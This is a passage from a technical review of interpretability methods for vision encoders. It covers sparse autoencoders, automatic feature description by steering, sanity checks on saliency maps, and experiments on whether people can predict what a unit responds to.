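For the first photograph, one entry reproduces the vector almost exactly, and the code identifies fur, which neither unit does on its own. For the second, the code contains the right two entries, but the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be because fur and wheel interfere as before, each lowering the other's score by 0.5. If their directions were at right angles, both scores would be 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect. Doubling all the scores would correct the second reconstruction but make the first about twice as long as it should be.

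This is why SAEs assume that meaningful features are nearly orthogonal directions, or almost at right angles to each other. The full assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has three parts: there are many more features than numbers in the vector, any two feature directions have a dot product close to zero, and only a few features are active at a time. Three directions in two dimensions cannot satisfy the second part, but vectors of 768 numbers have room for many directions that do.

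A dictionary can satisfy all three conditions and still contain entries that mean nothing to a person, because, as Chiaburu and colleagues point out, nothing in the mathematics connects the conditions to human perception. Real encoders also may not satisfy the conditions well. The dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 reconstructed more than 88% of the variation in the patch vectors, but many of its directions overlapped more than near-orthogonality allows, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions.

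Fel and colleagues suggest that a patch vector may instead combine positions between typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. A concept would then be a bounded region of the space, which a single direction would describe only roughly.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* found that, in tests on synthetic data, existing SAEs did not recover the hierarchical relations between broad features and the narrower ones beneath them. The paper proposes an alternative that chooses entries one at a time. It finds the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and then looks for the next entry in what is left.

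A dictionary entry can also fail to match what a person would call one feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) summarises three ways this can happen. "Striped belly" may split into one entry for stripes and one for the belly. A general entry may fail to activate in cases covered by a more specialised one, so that a "bird" entry, for example, does not activate for owls. Two things that usually occur together may also share an entry.

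Klotz and colleagues tested how well SAE entries for CLIP match attributes that people had annotated in bird photographs. Small groups of entries matched the attributes better than single entries did. Linear probes that used the whole vector did much better still, so some of the annotated information is in the embedding but not in any small set of entries. Making the dictionary larger often did not help. Beyond a moderate size, the matched entries of several SAE types responded less reliably to image edits that changed only the relevant attribute.

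An SAE's output covers most of what a vector contains at one layer, on every image, but it consists of scores and directions, without pictures or words. To find out what an entry responds to, a person still has to look at its top-activating images, which have all the limits of that method. Some entries are hard to interpret this way. Fel and colleagues found entries that are important for classification and are active everywhere in the picture except on a particular object. A heatmap for such an entry highlights grass, sky or walls, and a viewer could easily label the entry "background" without noticing that it depends on the object.

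### Naming features automatically

Looking through the images for 32,000 features by hand is impractical, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. Usually, a vision-language model receives the images that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. Ferrando and colleagues compared this with steering, a method that uses no photographs.

Steering requires an encoder that is already connected to a language model. The experimenters give it a plain white image. At a chosen layer, they add the feature's direction *d*, multiplied by a strength α, to the vector *h* at every position in the image:

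h ← h + α · d

The rest of the encoder and the language model then run as usual, with a prompt for a one-sentence description of the element highlighted in the image. Since the image is empty, the description should reflect the feature. A third method combines the two by giving the model the top images while adding the feature's direction.

They tested these methods on the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, with SAEs of 8,192 entries. Other programs scored the descriptions. For the overlap score, a segmentation model took images that strongly activate the feature and marked whatever the description mentioned. The score is the IoU between the marked regions and the feature's active patches. For the ranking score, an image generator made pictures from the description. The score is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random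 photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the language model received | Gemma 3: overlap | Gemma 3: ranking | InternVL3: overlap | InternVL3: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White image with steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden, with steering | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |
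| Top images with heatmaps and steering | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did about as well as top images on overlap but clearly worse on ranking. Combining steering with top images gave the best ranking scores for both models. The overlap scores separate the methods poorly, since even descriptions obtained by adding a random vector reached 0.149. At a later layer of Gemma 3, the combination again had the best ranking score (0.908), but steering alone had the best overlap score (0.204).

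Steering avoids errors caused by other things in the photographs. For one feature, the description from the top images was of a bird on a branch among blossoms, while with steering the model described dense, thin branches with small dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features where steering had the largest lead on overlap. For InternVL3, the description from top images with heatmaps named an animal when the feature was for background in 125 cases.

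Hiding the inactive patches reduced this error to 19 cases, so removing the animal from view prevents most of these errors. Steering did best on these 300 features, so the error is probably rarer across the whole dictionary.

Some of the description may come from the language model rather than the feature. The largest version of Gemma 3 described a stylised bird in flight when given the white image and the prompt with no added feature, while smaller versions correctly described white space. But the features do influence the descriptions. In a test on 1,000 features, the ranking score was 0.691 with the real directions and 0.439 with random vectors of the same length.

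Top images show which photographs activate a feature most. Steering shows what the language model outputs when the feature is present everywhere at an artificial strength, a state that photographs may never produce. Steering does not show when the feature becomes active on its own.

Ferrando and colleagues also used the descriptions to search a dictionary by meaning. Earlier research had found features for depth and perspective only in DINOv2, but this search found candidates for such features in Gemma 3's encoder, a version of SigLIP. The description of the candidate depth feature mentions a blurred background, so the feature may respond only to blur. The researchers call these findings anecdotal.

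### What a short name leaves out

A short description says that a feature responds to snow, but not how strongly, or what else activates it a little. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1 | image) + w₂ · P(concept 2 | image) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept is present, taken from human labels or SigLIP. The method fits the weights on the unit's whole range of activations and uses at most ten concepts. For the unit that responds to snow and dogs, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The formula covers moderate activations too, but its concepts still come from a list of words.

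How much is lost in words can be measured by comparing descriptions with the images they summarise. Gu and colleagues did this with an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the judge. They gave it evidence about a feature and two new photographs with similar embeddings, and it had to predict which photograph activates the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. For features of DINOv3, its accuracy in per cent was:

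| Evidence about the feature | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Both, plus edited images | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The same AI model had written the descriptions from the top images. On ImageNet, where the photographs show very different things, using the descriptions barely lowered the score. On birds and cars, it lowered the score by three to six points, probably because the differences that matter there are hard to put into words. Images with low activation helped most, since they show what the feature does not respond to. The test left out features that were active on more than 0.1% of images or mostly on backgrounds, so it provides little evidence about common features.

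The edited images in the last row show the effect of steering without using a language model. Gu and colleagues strengthen or weaken one feature in the patches where it is most active, and a separate decoder turns the changed vectors back into a picture. Strengthening the feature with the pale tails made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour rather than pose or flight.

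Such pictures have the same weakness as feature visualizations made with a learned generator, because the decoder may add details that are not in the representation. When Gu and colleagues fed edited pictures back into the encoder, the activation of a patch feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases.

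## Where does understanding get lost between the tool's output and the person?

To understand an encoder through a tool's output, a person first needs output that matches what the model computes. They then have to read it correctly, form a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, extend that hypothesis to images they have not seen, and use it for some purpose. An error at any of these steps can prevent understanding.

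A hypothetical feature responds to any regular grid of small bumps, such as the kernels on a corn cob, the studs on a toy brick or a sheet of bubble wrap. The photograph collection contains many corn cobs and few other grids of bumps, so the feature's top-activating images all show corn.

### Matching the output to the model

A feature visualization of the corn feature might show leaves and stalks, even though these hardly activate the feature in photographs. Someone who interprets the picture correctly would still be wrong about what activates the feature.

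In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately built mismatches between what a unit's feature visualization shows and what the unit responds to in photographs. They took two units of InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to donuts, and trained a small classifier to tell photographs from synthetic pictures. They then added a unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when it is synthetic. Feature visualization uses only synthetic pictures, so it shows donuts for the new unit, even though the unit responds to feathers in photographs. Scrambling the visualizations for the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

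They also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. For each class, they compared the activations caused by the synthetic picture with those caused by photographs of the class, layer by layer. They scaled the similarity so that 1 matches two photographs of the same class and 0 matches photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so in those layers the picture for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of airplanes are. The picture activates the final unit largely through different processing than the photographs do. This result concerns one older classifier, its last-layer units and a visualization method from 2017. VITAL, a newer method that matches activations in earlier layers to those of real images, should do better on this check, partly because it optimises for something similar to what the check measures.

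In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested classifier heatmaps by scrambling the network's weights, starting from the top layer, as Meijer and Bos later did for Distance Explainer. The heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. On a corn cob, an edge detector would outline the kernels and so appear to explain the bump feature very well.

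Looking at the maps was a poor way to notice the problem. With a method called Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the experimenters had randomised several blocks of layers. But when positive and negative values were treated as different, the map's correlation with the original had dropped to zero almost at once.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task, which weakened the case against Guided Backprop. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Its original failure may therefore be due as much to the use of photographs with one central object as to the method.

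Researchers have run similar tests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mainly those for language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common scores do not always separate SAEs for a trained network from SAEs for a network with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted parts of the SAE itself to random or nearly random values. Its interpretability score was still 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

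In their other experiment, they generated vectors without a language model, from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. They then trained four types of SAE on these vectors. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three found only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were frequent ones. If SAEs for image encoders behave the same way, they could easily miss a rare feature such as the bump grid.

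Explanations that use labelled concepts also depend on the images used to produce them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the collection. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Polysemantic units, which respond to several concepts, are probably not the main reason, because a unit's label from one collection usually scored below the method's cut-off in the other.

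A second method approximated the classifier's output with a weighted sum of concepts. For the class "corn field", the top concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight when the method used ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard when it used Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the results differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

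*CoProNN* (2024) confirms this sensitivity and describes a related problem in Broden, the image collection used by Network Dissection. Broden's images for "striped" show animals, while those for "dotted" and "chequered" show clothing, materials or computer drawings. A comparison of the corn feature with "dotted" could therefore fail because the dots are printed on fabric.

### Reading the output

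Suppose the heatmap for a corn cob is correct. It uses blue for areas that raise the feature's activation and red for areas that lower it, and the husk is red. A person who assumes that red means "important" will conclude that the feature responds to the husk.

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of this process called CUE, which divides understanding into perception, comprehension and interpretation. Perception means making out the parts of the display, which depends on properties such as contrast. Comprehension means working out what the parts encode, which is easier for people who know the conventions of heatmaps. Someone who sees red and blue clearly but mixes up what they stand for has made an error of comprehension. Interpretation means connecting the result to the image model's behaviour, which requires knowledge of the subject.

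In a test of CUE, 455 people saw 16 images with heatmaps in three colour schemes and judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct. Their average accuracy was 51.4%, close to chance, but their average confidence was 73%. The colour scheme made no significant difference to accuracy. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment were about as accurate as the others but less confident, and they found the task harder. The gap in confidence was wider with Cividis, a colour scheme designed for people with colour vision deficiency, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scheme.

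Labarta and colleagues regard this as support for CUE, but the support is limited. The experiment shows that people with and without impairments experience the same heatmaps differently. Because everyone scored near chance, it could hardly show that a less legible heatmap leads to worse understanding. They acknowledge that it also did not separate errors in reading the heatmaps from errors in the heatmaps themselves.

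A study with 125 participants by Ramaswamy and colleagues separates the two better. Participants marked which concepts from a list were present in a photograph. The interface turned their answers into scores for four scene classes, and they chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The experimenters used only photographs for which the correct answers would give the model's class the highest score, so anyone who recognised every concept could have predicted the model's output perfectly. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead.

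| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Even with eight concepts, participants overlooked more than a quarter of those present, and about a third of the predictions were wrong. With longer lists, participants took more time and were worse at recognizing the concepts, and the predictions did not improve. The advantage over example images was small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points).

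Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32. Recognition had already fallen at 16, so the limit for reading explanations accurately may be lower. The SAE mentioned earlier uses 96 active entries for a whole image, far more than either number.

A display can also be unsuitable for the question someone wants to answer. For example, someone can correctly read a heatmap of where a feature is active on one corn cob and still not learn how often that feature is active across a collection. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this problem from low visualization literacy, where people look for information in the wrong visual property, such as position instead of colour.

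### Forming a hypothesis

After reading the top-activating images correctly, most people would say that the feature detects corn. Every image they have seen supports this.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases of this error. A unit that responds to cartons can get the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons, and a unit for spiderwebs can get the label "spider". The paper's remedy is to pair each top image with a look-alike, the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average. A vision-language model then describes what the top images contain and the look-alikes lack.

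They also use the pairs to choose between candidate labels. If *a* is the CLIP embedding of a top image and *b* that of its look-alike, both scaled to length 1, the method computes

v = a − γ (a · b) b

and looks for the label whose text embedding fits the average of these vectors best, giving more weight to images with higher activation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose the first number of an embedding stands for bumps and the second for corn. With *a* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = (0, 1) and γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), so only the bumps remain. In real embeddings, the two directions may overlap, and removing all of one then also removes part of the other.

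For the corn feature, the look-alikes might be cobs still in their husks or distant maize fields. They would show that corn alone is not enough to activate the feature, and could lead to the better hypothesis "exposed kernels". But they would not reveal that toy bricks activate the feature too, because the method selects look-alikes for their low activation. The person would end up with a hypothesis that is too narrow.

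*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probing finds only concepts someone was already looking for, so a linear probe could confirm the bump-grid hypothesis but not suggest it.

Some hypotheses are too vague to be proved wrong. Almost any result fits "it responds to texture", whereas a result could contradict "it responds to toy bricks but not to gravel". Nuthalapati and colleagues list such untestable statements as their third gap and built a prototype to reduce them. In the prototype, a language model turns a person's comment into a precise statement, and the program adds a chart for checking it.

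In one example using a table of patient data, a user states that blood pressure contributes to increased diabetes progression in most patients. The program rewrites this as a comparison of two patient counts, and the new chart shows that the statement is false. In a trial with 25 people, participants who had missed an error in the original chart noticed it in 56% of cases after seeing the improved display. The trial did not include image models or a comparison group.

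### Extending the hypothesis to new images

Suppose someone does arrive at the hypothesis "a regular grid of small bumps". They have seen corn cobs with activations between 8 and 10, so they expect every such grid to score at least 8. But toy bricks score 5 and bubble wrap scores 4. The person has identified the right pattern but generalised the strength of the response from a few extreme cases.

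Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, argue that people usually generalise informally from a handful of explanations, and they measured how wrong these generalisations can be. In their example, a language model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" contributed 0.48 to the positive classification, on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader might infer that all words at least as positive contribute at least as much. This rule was correct for only 3.1% of the words it covered.

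ExSum describes such a rule with three numbers. Coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies, which is 1.6% of all words in this example. Validity is how often the rule is right when it applies. Sharpness measures how precise the rule's prediction is, and equals one minus the probability that a randomly chosen score would fall in the predicted range. The "memorable" rule had a sharpness of 99.8%. Widening the predicted range to between −0.01 and 1 raised validity to 90.4% but cut sharpness to 28.6%.

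The same measures would work for image features. "Bump grids score at least 8" rules out a lot but is often wrong, while "bump grids score above 0" is usually right but rules out little. A person who has seen only the top images can't tell which cutoff would balance the two.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that this limitation is severe in the worst case. They assumed that a person knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If they are 10 and 0, guessing 5 for every new image can never be off by more than 5. For neural networks in general, no other rule guarantees a smaller error, because for any rule there is a network with the same two extreme images and activations for which the rule is off by at least 5 on some image.

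The proof implies that a correct feature visualization needs further evidence, or strong assumptions about the network, before it supports predictions. It does not show that people will predict this badly with ordinary networks, which are not worst cases. Experiments in which people predict a unit's response have to test that.

### Using what one has understood

Even a correct hypothesis with accurate predictions can lead to a bad decision. For example, a crop-counting program that receives vectors from the encoder might mistake bubble wrap for corn. Someone who understands the bump feature might assume it causes the error and switch it off, but nothing would change because the program never used that feature.

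The explanation may also answer a question the person did not have. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a radiologist who has found a lesion in a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A good heatmap highlights the lesion, which the radiologist has already seen. The heatmap matches the model and the radiologist reads it correctly, but it does not help with the decision.

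### Two accounts of the gap

Afroogh and colleagues attribute such failures to three gaps. The knowledge gap is between the technical measures AI developers use and the concepts of the people who receive the explanation. For example, a pathologist thinks in terms of tissue structure and disease categories, and a heatmap contains neither. The interpretation gap is between the explanation and the model's actual processing. A radiologist may think highlighted pixels show diseased tissue when the model is responding to an invisible imaging artifact. The validation gap is between the statistical patterns in a model and the causes a doctor or scientist needs to know.

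Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, start instead from what a person is trying to understand. They distinguish three functions of an input *X*:

- the task, f(X), which gives the correct label
- the model's decision, g(X)
- the model's error, which is 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 elsewhere

If the crop program labels a sheet of bubble wrap "corn", f gives "bubble wrap", g gives "corn" and the error is 1. Someone can predict that the program will output "corn" without knowing whether that label is correct.

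Chen and colleagues used causal diagrams to work out which of these an explanation can help with. An explanation comes from the model, and they assume that the model's prediction already makes the best use of the information it has. A person who knows nothing about the task can therefore learn from the explanation how the model decides, but not what the correct label is or when the model is wrong. People who know something about the task can also compare the explanation with that knowledge. For example, a farmer who learns that the program relies on rows of bumps will realise that it could fail on bubble wrap.

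Chen and colleagues' experiments with people fit this account. Participants agreed with the model more often when the experimenters kept them from using their usual intuitions about the task, and also when an explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers say these results support the theory but do not directly test its theorems.

The two accounts agree that an explanation of a model is not an explanation of the world, and that the result depends on what people already know. Afroogh and colleagues emphasise the harm this prior knowledge does, because people assume that the model relies on whatever they consider important, whereas Chen and colleagues think it is what makes explanations useful for judging a model's answers. In the corn example, familiarity with corn leads people to the wrong hypothesis about the feature, but it also lets them notice when the program has labelled something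 else as corn.

None of Afroogh and colleagues' three gaps specifically covers the step from a few examples to new images, where the "memorable" rule failed. Their analysis focuses on explanations meant to help end users decide how much to trust a model, so it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what a feature responds to.

The framework of Chen and colleagues assumes a task with correct labels. A self-supervised encoder on its own has no such labels, so a person can only predict the counterpart of the model's decision, such as a feature's activation on a new image. A wrong prediction could come from a misleading picture, a misread colour or a hasty generalisation, and the framework does not distinguish between them.

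In the heatmap experiment by Labarta and colleagues, participants had to judge whether the classifier was right. Near-chance answers to that question are weak evidence about whether people understood what the classifier relied on, because the question is about model error.

### What a defender of the tools can answer

Afroogh and colleagues argue that explaining one model with a second, simpler one is self-defeating. If the second model is completely faithful, the first was interpretable all along, and if it is not, the relation between the two needs another explanation. A defender of explanation tools can reply that many tools for image encoders do not use a second model. Top-activating images record the encoder's own activations, and masking measures its response to altered pictures. Their output is incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be correct about what it covers, and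 further measurements on the encoder can check it. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that such tools help developers find faults in models.

The case against feature visualization is also limited. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network, always together with other methods, but not for confirming a hypothesis. *Sparks of Explainability* similarly defends using it alongside other tools because it helps against confirmation bias. For example, a synthetic picture of grey bumps and no corn would be a good reason to doubt the corn hypothesis, even if the network processes that picture differently from a photograph.

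A defender of explanation tools can treat any tool's output as a source of hypotheses. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAE features this way, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls intuition an indispensable first step that can mislead as easily as it enlightens. Someone with access to the encoder can photograph a toy brick and a heap of loose kernels and see within minutes which one activates the feature. This defense is much weaker for people who receive only a finished heatmap or label, because they cannot run the test.

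## Can people predict what a feature responds to after seeing its explanation?

The proof by Geirhos and colleagues covers only the worst case, so experiments are needed to measure how well people can predict the responses of ordinary networks. Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's response to a new input after seeing an explanation. Since 2020, researchers have measured it for single units, mostly with a forced-choice task.

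### The forced-choice task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task. A participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit most on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it least on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the one that activates the unit more and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time. Participants don't have to name the feature, and lay participants heard only that a computer program has "favorite images".

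The units were channels of InceptionV1, the older classifier from the feature visualization experiments, and a unit's activation was the channel's average over the whole image. To compare explanations, the experimenters used synthetic pictures made by feature visualization, photographs, or no images at all as references. The two new images were always photographs.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 units. They scored close to chance without reference images, 82% with synthetic images, and 92% with photographs. With photographs, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often very confident. The result surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs as a simple baseline for feature visualization to beat.

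Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. The synthetic pictures also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so they showed the units in a state that photographs do not produce.

A second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and 80 units. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, but knowing how such networks work evidently gives no large advantage. The number of reference images mattered more. With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 73% if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthetic. With nine images from each end of the activation range, they scored 91% with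 photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The same arrangement of synthetic images gave 82% in the first experiment, so the score for synthetic images depends considerably on which units and people are sampled.

These scores are meant as an upper bound, so the researchers made the choice as easy as they could. The strongly activating new photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, and the weakly activating one was among the last 20. A score of 92% therefore means that people can usually tell a photograph in the top 0.3% from one at the very bottom.

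Even so, after looking through the trials, the researchers wrote that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image". A few participants had described choosing by elimination. If they could tell which of the new photographs was the weakly activating one, the other had to be the answer.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A participant can do well in the forced-choice task with a wrong idea of what the feature responds to. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still pick the right photograph, because the eyes and the rest of the dog usually appear together. Supporters of feature visualization had argued that synthetic pictures avoid this problem, since the pictures contain only what causes the activation.

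Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For the eye unit, they would have to know that covering the eyes lowers the activation more than covering the legs does.

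Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image:

- synthetic pictures
- photographs
- a mixture of both
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no reference images

Participants chose correctly in 60% of trials without reference images, and in 66% to 68% with them, depending on which of the four kinds they saw. All four kinds improved accuracy significantly, but synthetic images were not significantly better than the others. Even the blurred photographs, which directly mark the important patch in nine other images, did no better than the other kinds.

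Without reference images, participants could only guess what a network is likely to respond to, and they were right 60% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues also checked some simple rules that ignore the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the square covers less of the main object gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy in which it covers the more uniform area. Participants with reference images did only three to five percentage points better than these rules.

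Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two first authors, who designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants when they did it themselves. Some trials may have been too hard, since accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. A large square can also cover a dog's eyes and nose together, so the experiment would miss any finer knowledge that participants had.

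The two experiments are compatible. People who have seen the images that activate a unit most strongly can recognise another one, which is enough for sorting photographs. But they often don't know which part of the image the unit responds to, and they need to know this to predict how the unit will respond when an image changes. The explanations helped only a little with these predictions.

### Nine models and less extreme images

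Models larger than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, might have clearer units, because a network with more units has less need to store several features in one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by running the forced-choice task on nine models. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most had learned from about a million labelled images, but two were CLIP models trained on 400 million images with captions.

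The experiment covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online participants. The results are based on the about 76,000 responses that passed all the quality checks. Thirty different people judged each unit.

With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for every model. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant, and participants scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models did not have more predictable units. Synthetic pictures were again less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both. The researchers did not test synthetic pictures on the vision transformers because there was no accepted way to make them for those models.

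The 80% average comes from new images that were again extreme, drawn from roughly the 200 most and 200 least activating images in a training set of about 1.28 million. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with less extreme new images for two models, ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it. The reference images were still the most extreme ones, so participants had the same explanation as before.

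| Difficulty | Where the strongly activating new image comes from | Images that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| easy | top 200 | fewer than 200 |
| medium | 99th percentile | about 12,800 |
| hard | 95th percentile | about 64,000 |
| very hard | 85th percentile | about 192,000 |

The weakly activating image moved inwards from the other end in the same way. At the medium level, accuracy had already fallen steeply with photographs and was close to chance with synthetic pictures. Accuracy with photographs kept falling at the harder levels, where the researchers did not test synthetic pictures.

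The medium level still uses images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of all images do. If people had learned from the explanation what the unit responds to, they should have recognised it in such an image, even if it was smaller or less distinct. Even the hardest level is easier than predicting the response to an arbitrary photograph, because 70% of all images activate the unit more strongly than one of the two images shown and less strongly than the other. Participants did not compare two images from that middle range.

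Almost every unit became harder to predict, but some units' scores dropped more than others. A high score at the easy level did not reliably indicate how much a unit's score would drop. Someone who selects "interpretable" units by their most activating images may therefore pick many whose responses to slightly less extreme images are unpredictable.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder levels were unfair. A unit might respond to one pattern in its most activating images and to a different one in images that activate it less. The reference images would then show the wrong pattern, and participants could not be expected to do well. The researchers argue that such a unit's activations should form separate clusters, with a small peak at the high end. They plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units and found a single peak with smoothly falling tails.

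This answers the objection only in part. The plots are for a different model from the two in the experiment, and a smooth distribution can still contain different patterns at different levels, as with Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50 unit for snow and dogs. Participants could read the reference images for such a unit perfectly and still fail. The explanation would be at fault rather than the participants, but they would be no better at predicting the unit.

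### Solving the task by elimination

A different objection casts doubt on the easy scores too. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants can find the right answer by working out what a unit does *not* respond to. In one trial from the 2023 experiment, the least activating reference images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. Anyone who sees corn in one of the new images can rule it out and choose the other, without knowing what the most activating images have in common. A few of Borowski's participants had described this strategy six years earlier.

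Colin and colleagues reran trials for two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, to measure how well participants could do by elimination alone. They kept the least activating reference images but replaced the most activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to, so participants who relied on recognising the feature should have scored 50%.

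For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Both results are above chance, but elimination works better for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32, so the two models' scores in the ordinary task have different baselines.

The published scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable. Subtracting each model's own baseline reverses the order:

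- ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points
- ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points

The new order is uncertain too. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, put the uncertainty of the published ResNet-50 score at about two points. If the ViT-B/32 score is equally uncertain, the 3.4-point difference between the two has a margin of error of about four points.

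Subtraction is also only one way to correct for a baseline. It treats every point above the baseline alike, although a model with a baseline of 60% has only 40 points left to gain and one with 53.6% has 46.4. An alternative is to assume that participants recognise the feature in a share *u* of the trials and always get these right, while in the rest they do as well as the control group. If *s* is the published score and *b* the baseline, then

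s = u + (1 − u) · b, so u = (s − b) / (1 − b)

This gives 57.5% (0.23/0.40) for ResNet-50 and 56.9% (0.264/0.464) for ViT-B/32, so the two scores are practically equal. With a baseline of 50% for both models, the formula would give 66% and 60%. The control experiment is good evidence that ResNet-50's published lead means little, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

### Making elimination harder

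The 2024 study tried to remove the shortcut rather than measure it. When the most and least activating images show different subjects, participants can sort them by subject alone. In the study's example trial, it is easier to see that the unit has nothing to do with monkeys than to find the pattern it does respond to.

To keep participants from relying on object category alone, Colin and colleagues showed images from the same categories on both sides of the screen. They looked up the categories of the most activating images and searched the 400 least activating ones for nine from the same categories. When they found too few, they used broader categories, such as dogs in general instead of a single breed.

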